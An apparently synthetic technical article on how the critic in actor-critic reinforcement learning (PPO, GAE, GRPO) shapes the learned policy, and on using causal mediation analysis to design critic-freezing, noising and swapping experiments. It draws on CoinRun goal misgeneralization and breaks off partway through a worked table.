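# Retraining agents with frozen, noised or swapped critics to test what the critic does to the learned policy

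## What the critic does during training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts in an environment and collects numerical rewards, and a learning rule makes the actions that led to more reward more probable. Many such systems train two neural networks together. The actor, also called the policy, chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and the learning rule uses that estimate in setting the direction and size of each change to the actor. Developers normally discard the critic after training, so any influence it had survives only in the actor's weights. Researchers can investigate that influence by retraining the agent with the critic frozen, corrupted or replaced, and comparing the resulting policies.

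In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The only source of reward was a coin that always lay at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it ran to the end of the level and mostly skipped the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent reached the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and the small gap could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

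Langosco and colleagues also looked at the critic. Its output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. This doesn't establish that the critic taught the actor to run right, because the agent might have run past the coin even with a different critic. Designing a test of this requires knowing where the critic enters the training.

### From rewards to advantages

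At each time step t, the environment is in a state s_t (in CoinRun, the picture on the screen), the agent takes an action a_t, and it receives a reward r_t. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the episode, with each reward multiplied by a discount γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. The policy π_θ(a|s) is the probability of each action in each state, where θ is the actor's weights. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s when the policy chooses the actions, and Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

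Nobody knows the true V or Q in a problem of any size. The critic is a network that approximates one of them, and from its output the algorithm builds an estimate Â_t of the advantage. The actor's update then has this form:

ĝ = average over t of [ ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t|s_t) · Â_t ]

The gradient term is the direction in weight space that makes a_t more probable. The advantage estimate is a number that multiplies this gradient. The update raises the action's probability if the estimate is positive and lowers it if the estimate is negative.

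Early methods used the raw return as the weight, but this makes the updates noisy. If every return in a game lies between 90 and 110, weighting by the return pushes up the probability of every action the agent tried, and bad actions get only a slightly smaller push than good ones. Subtracting 100 from each return first pushes the bad actions down. The 100 here is a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the action taken. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged (a later section proves this) and can greatly reduce how much individual updates vary around that average. The usual baseline is V(s).

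### One iteration of PPO

The CoinRun agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). When the actor and critic are separate networks, a PPO iteration runs as follows.

1. Collect rollouts. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps in several copies of the environment, and the program stores the states, actions, rewards and action probabilities.
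2. Query the critic for V(s_t) at every stored state.
3. Compute an advantage estimate for every stored action from the rewards and the critic's outputs.
4. Update the actor with several passes over the batch.
5. Refit the critic by regression, lowering the squared error between V(s_t) and a target built from the rewards just seen.

In step 4 the actor climbs a clipped objective. Let ρ_t be the probability of a_t under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximizes the average of

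min( ρ_t Â_t , clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) Â_t )

with ε typically 0.2. For an action with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action has become 20% more probable than it was. Clipping therefore limits how far one batch can move the policy. It does nothing about the sign of Â_t, and if an error in the critic turns a good action's advantage negative, PPO will make that action less probable.

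The order of the last two steps matters. In Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, the algorithm computes the advantages with the old critic and refits the critic only after updating the actor. The paper explains this order with an extreme case in which the critic is refitted first and overfits the new batch. The critic would then account for every reward in that batch, so the estimated advantages would all be zero and the actor would learn nothing.

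Some implementations put the actor and critic in one network with two outputs and train it on a single loss that combines the clipped objective with the critic's squared error. Refitting the critic then also changes features that the actor uses, so the critic affects the policy through these shared features as well as through the advantage.

### How the advantage estimate uses the critic

Step 3 is where the critic does its work, and the standard recipe for it is generalized advantage estimation, or GAE, from the 2015 paper. It starts from the residual

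δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

which is the reward just received, plus the critic's estimate for the next state, minus its estimate for the present one. If things went better than the critic predicted, δ_t is positive. The use of V(s_{t+1}) in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping. GAE then adds up the residuals from step t onwards, with weights that shrink geometrically:

Â_t = Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l δ_{t+l}

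The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At λ = 0 only δ_t remains, so the critic's value for the next state replaces all rewards after the current step. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the observed discounted return minus V(s_t), so the critic serves only as a baseline.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose an episode has three actions with rewards 0, 0 and 1, no discounting, and a critic that values the three states at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. We can lower the critic's estimate for the middle state from 0.5 to 0.1 and recompute the advantage of the first action.

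| λ | Middle state at 0.5 | Middle state at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With full bootstrapping, one wrong value makes PPO suppress an action that led to the reward. With λ = 1, the same error has no effect on this action, but it does change the advantage of the second action, because the wrong value is its baseline.

In practice, λ is mostly set between these ends. Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results in their 2015 control tasks with λ between 0.9 and 0.99. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that with a fixed λ below 1, the full observed return gets less weight in the estimates for early steps as episodes lengthen. At λ = 0.95 and 200 steps, its weight in the first action's estimate is 0.95 to the power 199, or about 0.00004. The other terms all contain the critic's estimate of some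 later state.

### Critics that the actor climbs directly

A critic can also estimate Q(s,a), which some algorithms for continuous actions, such as soft actor-critic, use to train the actor much more directly. The algorithm differentiates Q with respect to the action the actor proposes, then updates the actor's weights so that its next proposal scores higher. Rewards affect the actor only through the critic's training. If Q has a false peak, the actor will move toward it until new data correct the critic.

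"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" (2015) argued for learning V rather than Q because V has fewer inputs and is easier to learn, and because it lets λ set the balance between bootstrapped estimates and observed returns. An advantage computed from a learned Q allows only the high-bias estimate. The distinction is basic to experiments on the critic, since freezing V in PPO at λ = 1 freezes a baseline, whereas freezing Q in soft actor-critic fixes the value estimates that the actor is trained to increase.

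### Language models and the group average

PPO carried over to language models with little change. Each token the model writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic set-up, which keeps four large models: the actor, the critic, a reward model that scores finished responses, and a frozen reference copy of the starting policy. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic is typically a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of word predictions. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, the program replaces the reward model.

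The reward often arrives only once, after the last token, and many training runs set γ = λ = 1. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that under these conditions the advantage of every token is G − V(s_t), where G is the final reward. Because G is the same for every token in a response, all differences in credit between those tokens come from the critic. If G is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the ideal critic outputs the probability of eventual success given the text so far, and *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds its method on this interpretation. Real critics may not provide useful differences in credit, since *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that they distinguish one response from another but fail to track changes in value within a response.

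The critic is also expensive. It is usually about as large as the policy, so it roughly doubles the memory a run needs, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without it. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline:

Â_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is the reward of response i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25, so before the division the correct ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Every token in a response receives the same number. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

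After the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, most open-source projects dropped the critic, but it has since begun to return. Wei and colleagues compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which does not, in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They found that PPO generally leads when each update uses few trajectories. On short mathematics problems, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at batches of about a thousand and matched the most lightly bootstrapped version at 256. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with episodes of 200 steps, lightly bootstrapped PPO still led at the largest batch of 65,536.

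These comparisons come close to the retraining experiment because they replace one source of baselines with another, but they measure only scores. Two CoinRun agents could score equally well on the training levels while one heads for coins and the other for walls. We also learn little about Q-type critics from the language-model methods. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), existing actor-critic methods for language models use the critic only in the PPO style, and nobody has yet explored learning directly through the critic in that setting.

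### Measuring how good a critic is

The usual gauge of a critic's quality is explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for:

EV = 1 − Var(G − V(s)) / Var(G)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0 for a constant. When it is negative, the critic predicts returns worse than a constant would, and subtracting its output adds noise to the advantages. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent to work in a Linux terminal, with one attempt per task and therefore no group to average over. In an earlier campaign that started with an untrained critic, explained variance was negative in 30 of 58 logged steps. It began at −33.6, which means the variance of the prediction errors was almost 35 times that of the returns. *T1* trained the critic before the main run, where explained variance settled between 0.71 and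 0.86.

High explained variance can mislead, though. Adding 5 to every prediction doesn't change it, because a constant shift has no variance. A critic can also score well just by predicting which problems are hard. Li and colleagues used their critic to score partial responses from their policy after 256 tokens. It separated eventual successes from failures very well over the whole set, but its ranking of attempts at the same problem was close to chance.

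A better critic also doesn't guarantee a better policy. In trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11 by increasing the critic's learning rate, but the reward stayed flat. They suspected the training data was the problem, so perhaps no critic could have helped in those runs. Either way, explained variance describes the critic and doesn't show how it affects the actor.

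### Changing the critic and training again

Measuring that effect requires an intervention, and there are three main kinds. A frozen critic keeps its weights fixed while the actor continues training. A noised critic has its output randomly perturbed before it enters the advantage. A swapped critic is replaced by another source of value estimates, such as a constant, sampled returns or the critic from another run. Published experiments cover parts of all three. Li and colleagues froze a critic, but they also used it as the reward, which changes far more than the baseline. Pan and colleagues added noise to a converged critic in one experiment, and in another they replaced the critic with the batch's average return during early training.

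Inspecting the trained critic would take much less work than retraining agents, but CoinRun shows how it can lead to wrong predictions about the policy. Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic's output peaked just before the wall, so anyone predicting the policy from the critic would have expected the agent to stop there or turn back. Instead, the agent continued through the wall all 114 times it got there.

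PPO uses V to weight actions that the policy has tried, rather than to send the actor towards the states with the highest V. In training the episode ended at the coin, so no update concerned what lay behind the wall, and the critic's values there are extrapolated. The finished critic is also only the last of many versions, and the actor learned mostly from earlier ones, which the developers have usually overwritten.

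Even if the agent had stopped at the wall, in agreement with the critic, this would have been little evidence that the critic taught it to. Both networks could have learned to respond to the wall separately, because they trained on the same levels, where the wall and coin always appeared together. Retraining the agent with a different critic can distinguish between these explanations.

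## The critic as a mediator between reward and policy

In CoinRun, the reward may have led the actor to the wall through the critic or by some other route. Medical researchers have a similar problem when they ask how much of the benefit of quitting smoking comes from lower blood pressure. They call blood pressure a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Mediation analysis tries to separate the effect that passes through the mediator from the rest of the effect. For a trained agent, the cause is the reward function, the mediator is the critic, and the outcome is some behaviour of the finished policy.

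### The causal graph of a training run

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and the arrows may not form a loop. Training does loop, because the critic affects the policy, the policy determines the data, and the next critic learns from those data. Unrolling the graph solves this by giving each iteration its own copy of the critic, the batch of data and the policy. For PPO with separate networks, the main arrows in iteration k are these:

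- The reward function, critic k and batch k all point to update k, because the advantage estimates combine the rewards in the batch with the critic's values.
- Update k points to policy k+1, which points to batch k+1.
- The reward function, batch k and critic k all point to critic k+1, because the regression starts from the old critic's weights and fits targets built from the new rewards.

The reward function stays the same throughout a run and directly affects every actor update and every critic refit. A critic with random initial weights has no information about the reward, so in the first iteration the reward affects the actor only directly. From the second iteration on, it also affects the actor through the critic.

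These two routes soon mix, because an influence of the reward that at first bypassed the critic later passes through it. The reward changes update 1, which changes policy 2 and therefore batch 2, and critic 3 learns from batch 2.

Some algorithms have only one of the routes. GRPO has no critic, so the whole effect of the reward is direct. In soft actor-critic, where the actor climbs Q, the whole effect runs through the critic. PPO has both routes, and only there does it make sense to ask how much each one contributes. (Shared layers add another route, which a later section covers.)

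### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(x, m) be the share of episodes in which the finished policy shows the behaviour after training with reward x and critic m. Here m stands for the whole sequence of critics, one per iteration, and M(x) is the sequence that ordinary training with reward x would produce. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, sets out four quantities. Applied to a change from reward B to reward A, and averaged over random seeds, they are:

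- **Total effect:** E[Y(A, M(A))] − E[Y(B, M(B))]. The reward changes and the critic changes with it.
- **Controlled direct effect:** E[Y(A, m)] − E[Y(B, m)]. The reward changes while the experimenter holds the critic at some chosen m.
- **Natural direct effect:** E[Y(A, M(B))] − E[Y(B, M(B))]. The reward changes, but the critic stays as it would have been under reward B.
- **Natural indirect effect:** E[Y(B, M(A))] − E[Y(B, M(B))]. The reward stays at B, and only the critic changes to what it would have been under reward A.

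Each possible choice of critic has its own controlled direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding variables constant can block the route through the critic but not the direct one. The natural effects get around this by giving the two routes different rewards. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the natural direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* back to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who called it the pure direct effect.

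Pearl distinguishes controlled from natural direct effects using the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it is measured with aspirin at its untreated level, which is zero, and the treatment does nothing without aspirin. The controlled direct effect with aspirin present is large. If aspirin alone does nothing, the natural indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. The cure requires both the direct and indirect routes, and neither natural effect includes their interaction.

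### Four retrained agents

Suppose an experimenter can train agents with reward A or B and, independently, with a critic of the kind that reward A or B produces. (A later section explains how to build such a critic.) The outcome is the share of episodes in which the agent ends up at the wall. These numbers are invented:

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward A** | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| **Reward B** | 0.60 | 0.20 |

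Each cell label gives the reward first and the critic second, so BA means reward B with critic A. The total effect of the reward is AA − BB = 0.60. The direct effect depends on which critic the experimenter holds fixed. It is AA − BA = 0.20 with critic A and AB − BB = 0.50 with critic B.

*On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) calls the total effect minus the direct effect the "portion eliminated", which here is how much of the reward's effect would disappear if someone fixed the critic. Fixing critic A eliminates 0.40 of the total effect of 0.60, and fixing critic B eliminates 0.10. Depending on which critic was fixed, an experimenter who ran only one comparison could report that the critic accounts for two thirds of the effect or one sixth.

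Neither report has an arithmetic error. The reward and critic interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. In this table, either one alone is nearly enough to produce the behaviour. Reward A alone raises the share from 0.20 to 0.70, critic A alone raises it to 0.60, and both together raise it only to 0.80. If the two effects added up, the AA cell would be 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.40 = 1.10, which is 0.30 more than the actual value.

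The interaction in this example would remain on the odds scale, which has no upper limit, so it can't come only from the fact that a share can't exceed 1. The odds of the behaviour are 0.25 in BB. Reward A alone multiplies them by 9.3, and critic A alone multiplies them by 6. If these effects multiplied together, the odds in AA would be 14, or a share of 0.93. The actual share in AA is well below this.

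If the BA and AB cells contain the critics that the natural definitions require, the natural direct effect is 0.50 and the natural indirect effect is BA − BB = 0.40. They sum to 0.90, but the total effect is 0.60. Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to sum to the total only in linear models. In general, the total equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from A back to B. Here that reverse effect is AB − AA = −0.10, so the total is 0.50 − (−0.10) = 0.60.

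Miles avoids the minus sign by defining the natural indirect effect with the new reward already in place, as AA − AB, which is 0.10 here. Robins and Greenland had called this the total indirect effect. Two papers could therefore report "natural indirect effects" of 0.40 and 0.10 from the same four cells. Averaging over the two orders of change gives 0.35 for the direct route and 0.25 for the critic, but hides the interaction. Reporting all four cells is safer.

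### Why ordinary training logs are not enough

Retraining is expensive, and mediation analysis has a formula that needs only records of ordinary runs. In the simplest case the natural direct effect is

Σ_m [ E(Y | A, m) − E(Y | B, m) ] · P(m | B)

For each critic m, the analyst compares runs that had m under reward A with runs that had m under reward B, then averages the differences, weighting each by how often m occurs under B. This works when the analyst has measured and adjusted for every variable, other than the reward, that influences both the critic and the outcome, and when the reward doesn't affect those variables.

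The batches of data violate this condition. Suppose one run under reward A happens to find the coin early. This unusual data changes the run's later critics, and it also changes the policy through the rewards in each update. Runs with different critics therefore have different data, so their policies would differ even if the critic had no influence.

Adjusting for the data causes another problem because earlier critics partly determine each batch. Comparing only runs with the same batch 2 removes any effect critic 1 had on the policy through that batch. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti (2012), in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments*, first published in 2006, discuss this structure for sequential medical treatments, where one variable can carry the effect of an earlier treatment and confound the effect of a later one. The g-formula, a method Robins developed in the 1980s, handles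 this structure for controlled effects. But VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Mediation Analysis with Time-Varying Exposures and Mediators*, state that the data do not identify natural effects when earlier causes and mediators affect the confounders. Even unlimited data of this kind would then be compatible with different values of the effect.

This is because computing Y(A, M(B)) requires batch 2 in the unrolled graph to have two different values. The actor must receive the batch that an agent with reward A and critics B would collect, while the critic must receive the batch that an ordinary agent with reward B would collect. In any actual run, both receive the same batch. Causal theorists call such a variable a recanting witness, and *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) reports a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that, in most settings, natural effects can be identified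 only if there is no recanting witness.

Training a thousand agents with randomly assigned rewards wouldn't remove the difficulty. Miles notes that a confounder that the cause itself affects can exist even in a well-controlled randomized experiment. A more basic obstacle with neural networks is that two runs practically never produce the same critic, so the formula has no matching runs to compare. Any summary that does match across runs will leave out something the updates used.

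### Replaying a recorded critic

An experimenter could measure natural effects if they could treat the same unit twice. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) describe giving a subject one treatment and recording the mediator, then giving the same subject the other treatment with the mediator set to the recorded value. This is usually impossible with patients because the first treatment has already changed them.

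An experimenter can restart a training run from the same initial weights and stream of random numbers. To get the BA outcome, Y(B, M(A)), for a seed, they train with reward A and save the critic's weights at every iteration. They then restart the seed with reward B and, instead of refitting the critic, load saved critic k for update k. Swapping the rewards gives AB, and ordinary runs give AA and BB, so each seed needs four runs. Averaging over seeds gives the natural effects directly, without the mediation formula.

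The experimenter must save the critic network rather than the values it computed, because the new policy visits states that have no saved values. The network can output a value for any state.

Replaying a critic into its own run, with the original reward and seed, is a good test of the experimental setup because the resulting policy should match the original exactly. Miles lists the general version of this as an assumption called composition, under which setting a mediator to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. One can check this assumption in a training run. If the policies differ, the hardware may have introduced randomness, or the critic may affect the actor by a route that the replay doesn't reproduce.

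The harder problem is that the saved critics belong to a different policy. Critic k learned the returns of the reward-A agent at iteration k from the states that agent visited. By that iteration the reward-B agent behaves differently, and it may visit states where the saved critic has to extrapolate. The BA cell therefore differs from BB both because the critic encodes information about reward A and because it no longer tracks the policy being trained. Both differences are part of the natural indirect effect by definition, but only the first bears on whether the critic transmits the reward's influence to the actor.

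An extra arm can help here, in which the experimenter replays a reward-B critic from another seed into the reward-B run. This critic has the right reward but the wrong policy. If this alone moves the behaviour from 0.20 to 0.50, most of the apparent effect in BA could come from the mismatch between critic and policy. The control is imperfect because two agents with the same reward probably behave more alike than two with different rewards, so the mismatch in BA may be larger.

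### Drawing the critic from a pool of runs

Medical researchers mostly can't replay anything, so they changed the quantity they estimate. In 2014 VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins proposed what are now called interventional effects. These are defined by giving each person a random draw from the mediator values that similar people would have had under the other treatment, rather than the value that person would have had. Data can identify these effects even when the treatment affects a confounder of the mediator and outcome. VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen extended them to treatments and mediators that change over time, as they do in a training run.

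For an agent, the experimenter trains many runs with each reward and saves every critic sequence. Let G(A) be a sequence drawn at random from the reward-A runs, independently of the seed that will receive it, and G(B) the same for reward B. In the form that Miles gives, the effects are

- direct: E[Y(A, G(B))] − E[Y(B, G(B))]
- indirect: E[Y(A, G(A))] − E[Y(A, G(B))]

Drawing a whole sequence of critics from one run keeps successive critics consistent with each other. If each iteration's critic came from a random run instead, the experiment would measure a different quantity and the value estimates would jump between updates.

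The two effects add up to E[Y(A, G(A))] − E[Y(B, G(B))]. This sum generally differs from the ordinary total effect, because even the AA and BB agents train with another run's critic. Adding intact arms, where each agent keeps its own critic, lets researchers measure the difference between the two totals.

Miles also shows that an interventional indirect effect can be non-zero when the mediator transmits no effect in any individual. In an invented example, there are two equally common kinds of seed. In the first kind, changing the reward from B to A changes the critic from "low" to "high", but the policy ignores the critic. In the second kind, the critic is low under either reward, but a high critic would raise the behaviour from 0.20 to 0.80. The reward therefore doesn't affect the policy through the critic in any seed. But half the critics in the reward-A pool are high, so agents of the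 second kind that draw from this pool get a high critic half the time. This raises their average by 0.30, and the indirect effect over all seeds is 0.15. Replaying each seed's own critic would correctly give zero.

This matters less if all seeds respond to the reward and critic in about the same way. But seeds often lead to quite different policies, so own-seed replay is better for claims about what happened inside particular runs. Interventional effects are still useful for predicting what a typical reward-A critic would do to an agent it didn't train with. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) repeats both objections and proposes another kind of intervention to address them.

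### Giving the actor and the critic different rewards

An experiment can avoid foreign critics altogether by splitting the cause into parts, as Robins and colleagues do, instead of manipulating the mediator. In their example, smoking affects heart attacks partly by raising blood pressure. Suppose nicotine acts only through blood pressure and the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect it. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then isolate the direct effect of smoking without setting anyone's blood pressure.

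PPO's reward can also be split, because the program uses it both to estimate advantages and to compute the critic's regression targets. Ordinary training uses the same reward for both, but the experimenter can compute the residuals δ_t with reward B and fit the critic to returns under reward A. The critic still learns from the current policy's data, so it doesn't lag behind the policy as a replayed critic does. The AA and BB cells are ordinary training, so the split doesn't change the total effect.

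However, one of the conditions in the cigarette example fails here. Changing the reward in the advantages changes the policy, which changes the data and then the critic, as if the other toxins also raised blood pressure. The BA critic estimates how much A-reward the current agent will collect, but that agent has been learning from reward B. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect* (2025) concludes that splitting the cause does not capture the indirect effect when such intermediate confounders exist. The experiment still measures the effect of changing the reward in the critic's targets, which is what a developer needs to know to predict what would happen if the critic trained on the wrong reward.

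### What each critic intervention estimates

An experiment's estimand is the quantity it is meant to estimate. In the table, each intervention applies to agents trained with reward A and agents trained with reward B, and the last column gives the estimand of the resulting comparison.

| Intervention | Route from reward to critic | Estimand |
|---|---|---|
| Same frozen critic for both rewards | Cut | Controlled direct effect at that critic |
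| Constant in place of the critic | Cut | Controlled direct effect at that constant |
| Average return of the batch in place of the critic | Replaced by a route from reward to average | Total effect under a different algorithm |
| Noise added to the critic's output | Still there, with noise | Total effect under noisier training |
| Replay of the same seed's critic from the other reward | Set to the other reward | Natural direct and indirect effects |
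| Replay of a randomly drawn run's critic | Set to a random draw for the chosen reward | Interventional direct and indirect effects |
| Critic trained alongside the actor on the other reward | Set to the other reward, but the data still depend on the actor's reward | Separate effects of the reward in the advantages and in the critic's targets |

Freezing the critic yields a direct effect of the reward on the policy only if both groups get the same frozen weights. If each group first trains a critic on its own reward and then freezes it, the critic still varies with the reward. Didelez and colleagues state the general requirement for a direct effect, that the mediator must arise in the same way while the cause changes. A noised critic doesn't meet this requirement, because its output still depends on the reward. It would come close only if the noise were large enough to obscure that output,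 and the agent would then be training with random baselines.

According to the same paper, the total effect minus a controlled direct effect should not be treated as an indirect effect. A controlled direct effect can vary with the level of the mediator even when the cause does not affect the mediator, so the difference can be non-zero without any mediation. This mistake is especially easy to make with a frozen critic, because its weights might come from random initialization, and the direct effect at a random critic could be quite different from both 0.20 and 0.50 in the example.

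Many experiments use only one reward and compare an intact critic with a changed one. They estimate the critic's effect on the policy under that reward, which is the second step in the path from reward to critic to policy. In the example, swapping critic A for critic B lowers the behaviour by 0.10 under reward A and by 0.40 under reward B, from 0.60 to 0.20. An experimenter who trained only with reward A might conclude that the critic hardly matters.

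## When a changed critic changes the average update

When the actor and critic are separate networks, the critic affects the policy only through the actor's updates. An experimenter can therefore work out, before training any agents, how a changed critic could affect the actor's update, averaged over sampling noise. This average may stay exactly the same, shift or even reverse, depending mostly on the advantage estimator, and in PPO on λ.

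### Why a baseline cancels

Let b(s) be any function of the state, such as the output of a badly trained critic. Subtracting b(s) from the return subtracts b(s)∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) from the update. The average of this term over the policy's actions is

E_a[ b(s) ∇_θ log π_θ(a|s) ] = b(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) · ∇_θ π_θ(a|s) / π_θ(a|s) = b(s) ∇_θ Σ_a π_θ(a|s) = b(s) ∇_θ 1 = 0

The probabilities in the second expression cancel, which leaves the gradient of their sum. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.

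The proof holds even if the baseline b is inaccurate. Suppose a policy chooses between action L, with return 1, and action R, with return 0, and its only weight, θ, is the log-odds of L. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for L and −p for R, where p is the probability of L. At p = 0.5 with a baseline of 1,000, choosing L gives an update of −499.5 and choosing R gives +500. Their average is 0.25, the same as with a baseline of 0 or 0.5. A policy that learned from single samples with this baseline would change erratically, but the average update is still correct.

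Schulman and colleagues (2015) prove a more general version, in which b may depend on every state and action before a_t. This covers the critics of language models, which read all the text so far. But the result concerns only the average update, and *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the choice of baseline can still affect where training ends.

### When the cancellation fails

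The proof takes b outside the sum over actions, so b can't depend on the action the policy draws. An action-dependent baseline φ(s,a) needs a correction term, the gradient of its average over the policy's actions, which the algorithm adds back to the update. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) examined the code of several such methods in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. One of them, Q-Prop, divided the main term by its standard deviation in the batch but left the correction term undivided, so the two no longer matched. They fixed this and trained ten seeds of each version. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, another simulated robot, the original code beat TRPO, the predecessor of PPO, but the repaired version only did about as well. The gain that Q-Prop's developers had credited to lower variance came from a changed update direction.

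A baseline can also depend on the action indirectly. If the program fits the critic to a batch and then uses it to compute advantages for the same batch, V(s_t) contains information about what followed a_t. Tucker and colleagues found that another method's code ran the steps in this order. That order did best of the variants on Humanoid, but the biased variants were unstable on HalfCheetah.

GRPO's group average has a milder form of the problem, because the average subtracted from each response's reward includes that reward. With n responses, this multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/n, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives prompts different weights and so can change the direction of the update summed over prompts.

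Nonlinear processing after the baseline is subtracted can also let the critic change the average update, because the baseline term averages to zero only if later steps treat positive and negative contributions alike. For example, many PPO implementations divide all advantages in a batch by their standard deviation. Within one batch, this changes only the length of the update, but a poor critic raises the standard deviation and so shortens the step. Clipping and the optimizer are also nonlinear, and a later section covers them.

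### Bootstrapping puts the critic in the target

Only at λ = 1 is V purely a baseline. To see where else it enters at lower λ, one can collect the terms of the GAE sum by state:

Â_t = −V(s_t) + Σ_{l≥0} (γλ)^l [ r_{t+l} + (1−λ)γV(s_{t+l+1}) ]

The first term still cancels on average. The values inside the brackets belong to later states, and a_t influences which states the agent reaches. These values are part of the target, the quantity the actor learns to increase.

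Schulman and colleagues explain this in terms of reward shaping, which adds γV(s') − V(s) to the reward for each move from s to s'. A high-value state therefore raises the reward when the agent enters it and lowers the reward when the agent leaves. Under the original discount γ, the increase and decrease cancel, so shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, however wrong V is. The shaped reward equals the residual δ_t, and GAE sums these residuals under the steeper discount γλ. The decrease then counts for less and cancels only part of the earlier increase.

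Setting λ < 1 generally biases the update unless V is exactly right for the current policy. When V is exact, the shaped rewards after the first average zero, so discounting them more steeply removes only noise.

The expression in brackets also appears in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021), which trains an agent on a new problem with reward r + (1−λ)γh(s') and discount γλ, where h is a fixed guess at the value of each state. An actor that uses GAE with a fixed critic V follows, in each state, the advantages of this new problem with V in place of h. Its average update isn't quite the gradient of the new problem's return, because it doesn't weight states by the steeper discount γλ. If the critic keeps training, the new problem changes at every iteration.

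Cheng and colleagues give an example with a chain of ten states. The best policy always moves right, but this means passing a penalty, and there is a small reward nearby on the left. With h = 0 and λ = 0.5, the best policy for the new problem is short-sighted. Using that policy's value function as h still didn't lead to the best policy for the original problem. Using the value function of a random policy did, even though the random policy earns less from the starting state. Its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as the optimal ones. In a swap experiment, then, a critic from a higher-scoring run won't necessarily lead to a better policy.

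### Two branches and a wrong critic

A small example shows how much a wrong critic can change the update. The agent chooses once between branch L, which ends with a reward of 1, and branch R, which ends with a reward of 0. The reward arrives k steps after the choice, where k is at least 1, and γ = 1. The critic reverses the values of the branches, assigning 0 to every state on L and 1 to every state on R, and it gives the starting state some value v.

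On branch L, the first residual is 0 − v, the intermediate ones are zero, and the last is 1 because the reward comes as a surprise. The advantage of choosing L is therefore λ^k − v. On branch R, the first residual is 1 − v and the last is −1, since the reward that the critic predicted never arrives. The advantage of R is 1 − λ^k − v. The gap between them is

Â_L − Â_R = 2λ^k − 1

The baseline v has dropped out. With the one-weight policy from before, the expected update to the log-odds of L is p(1 − p) times the gap, so the sign of the gap determines which branch the policy learns to prefer. These are its values:

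| Steps to the reward, k | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 14 | −0.54 | −0.02 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 50 | −0.99 | −0.85 | 0.21 | 1 |

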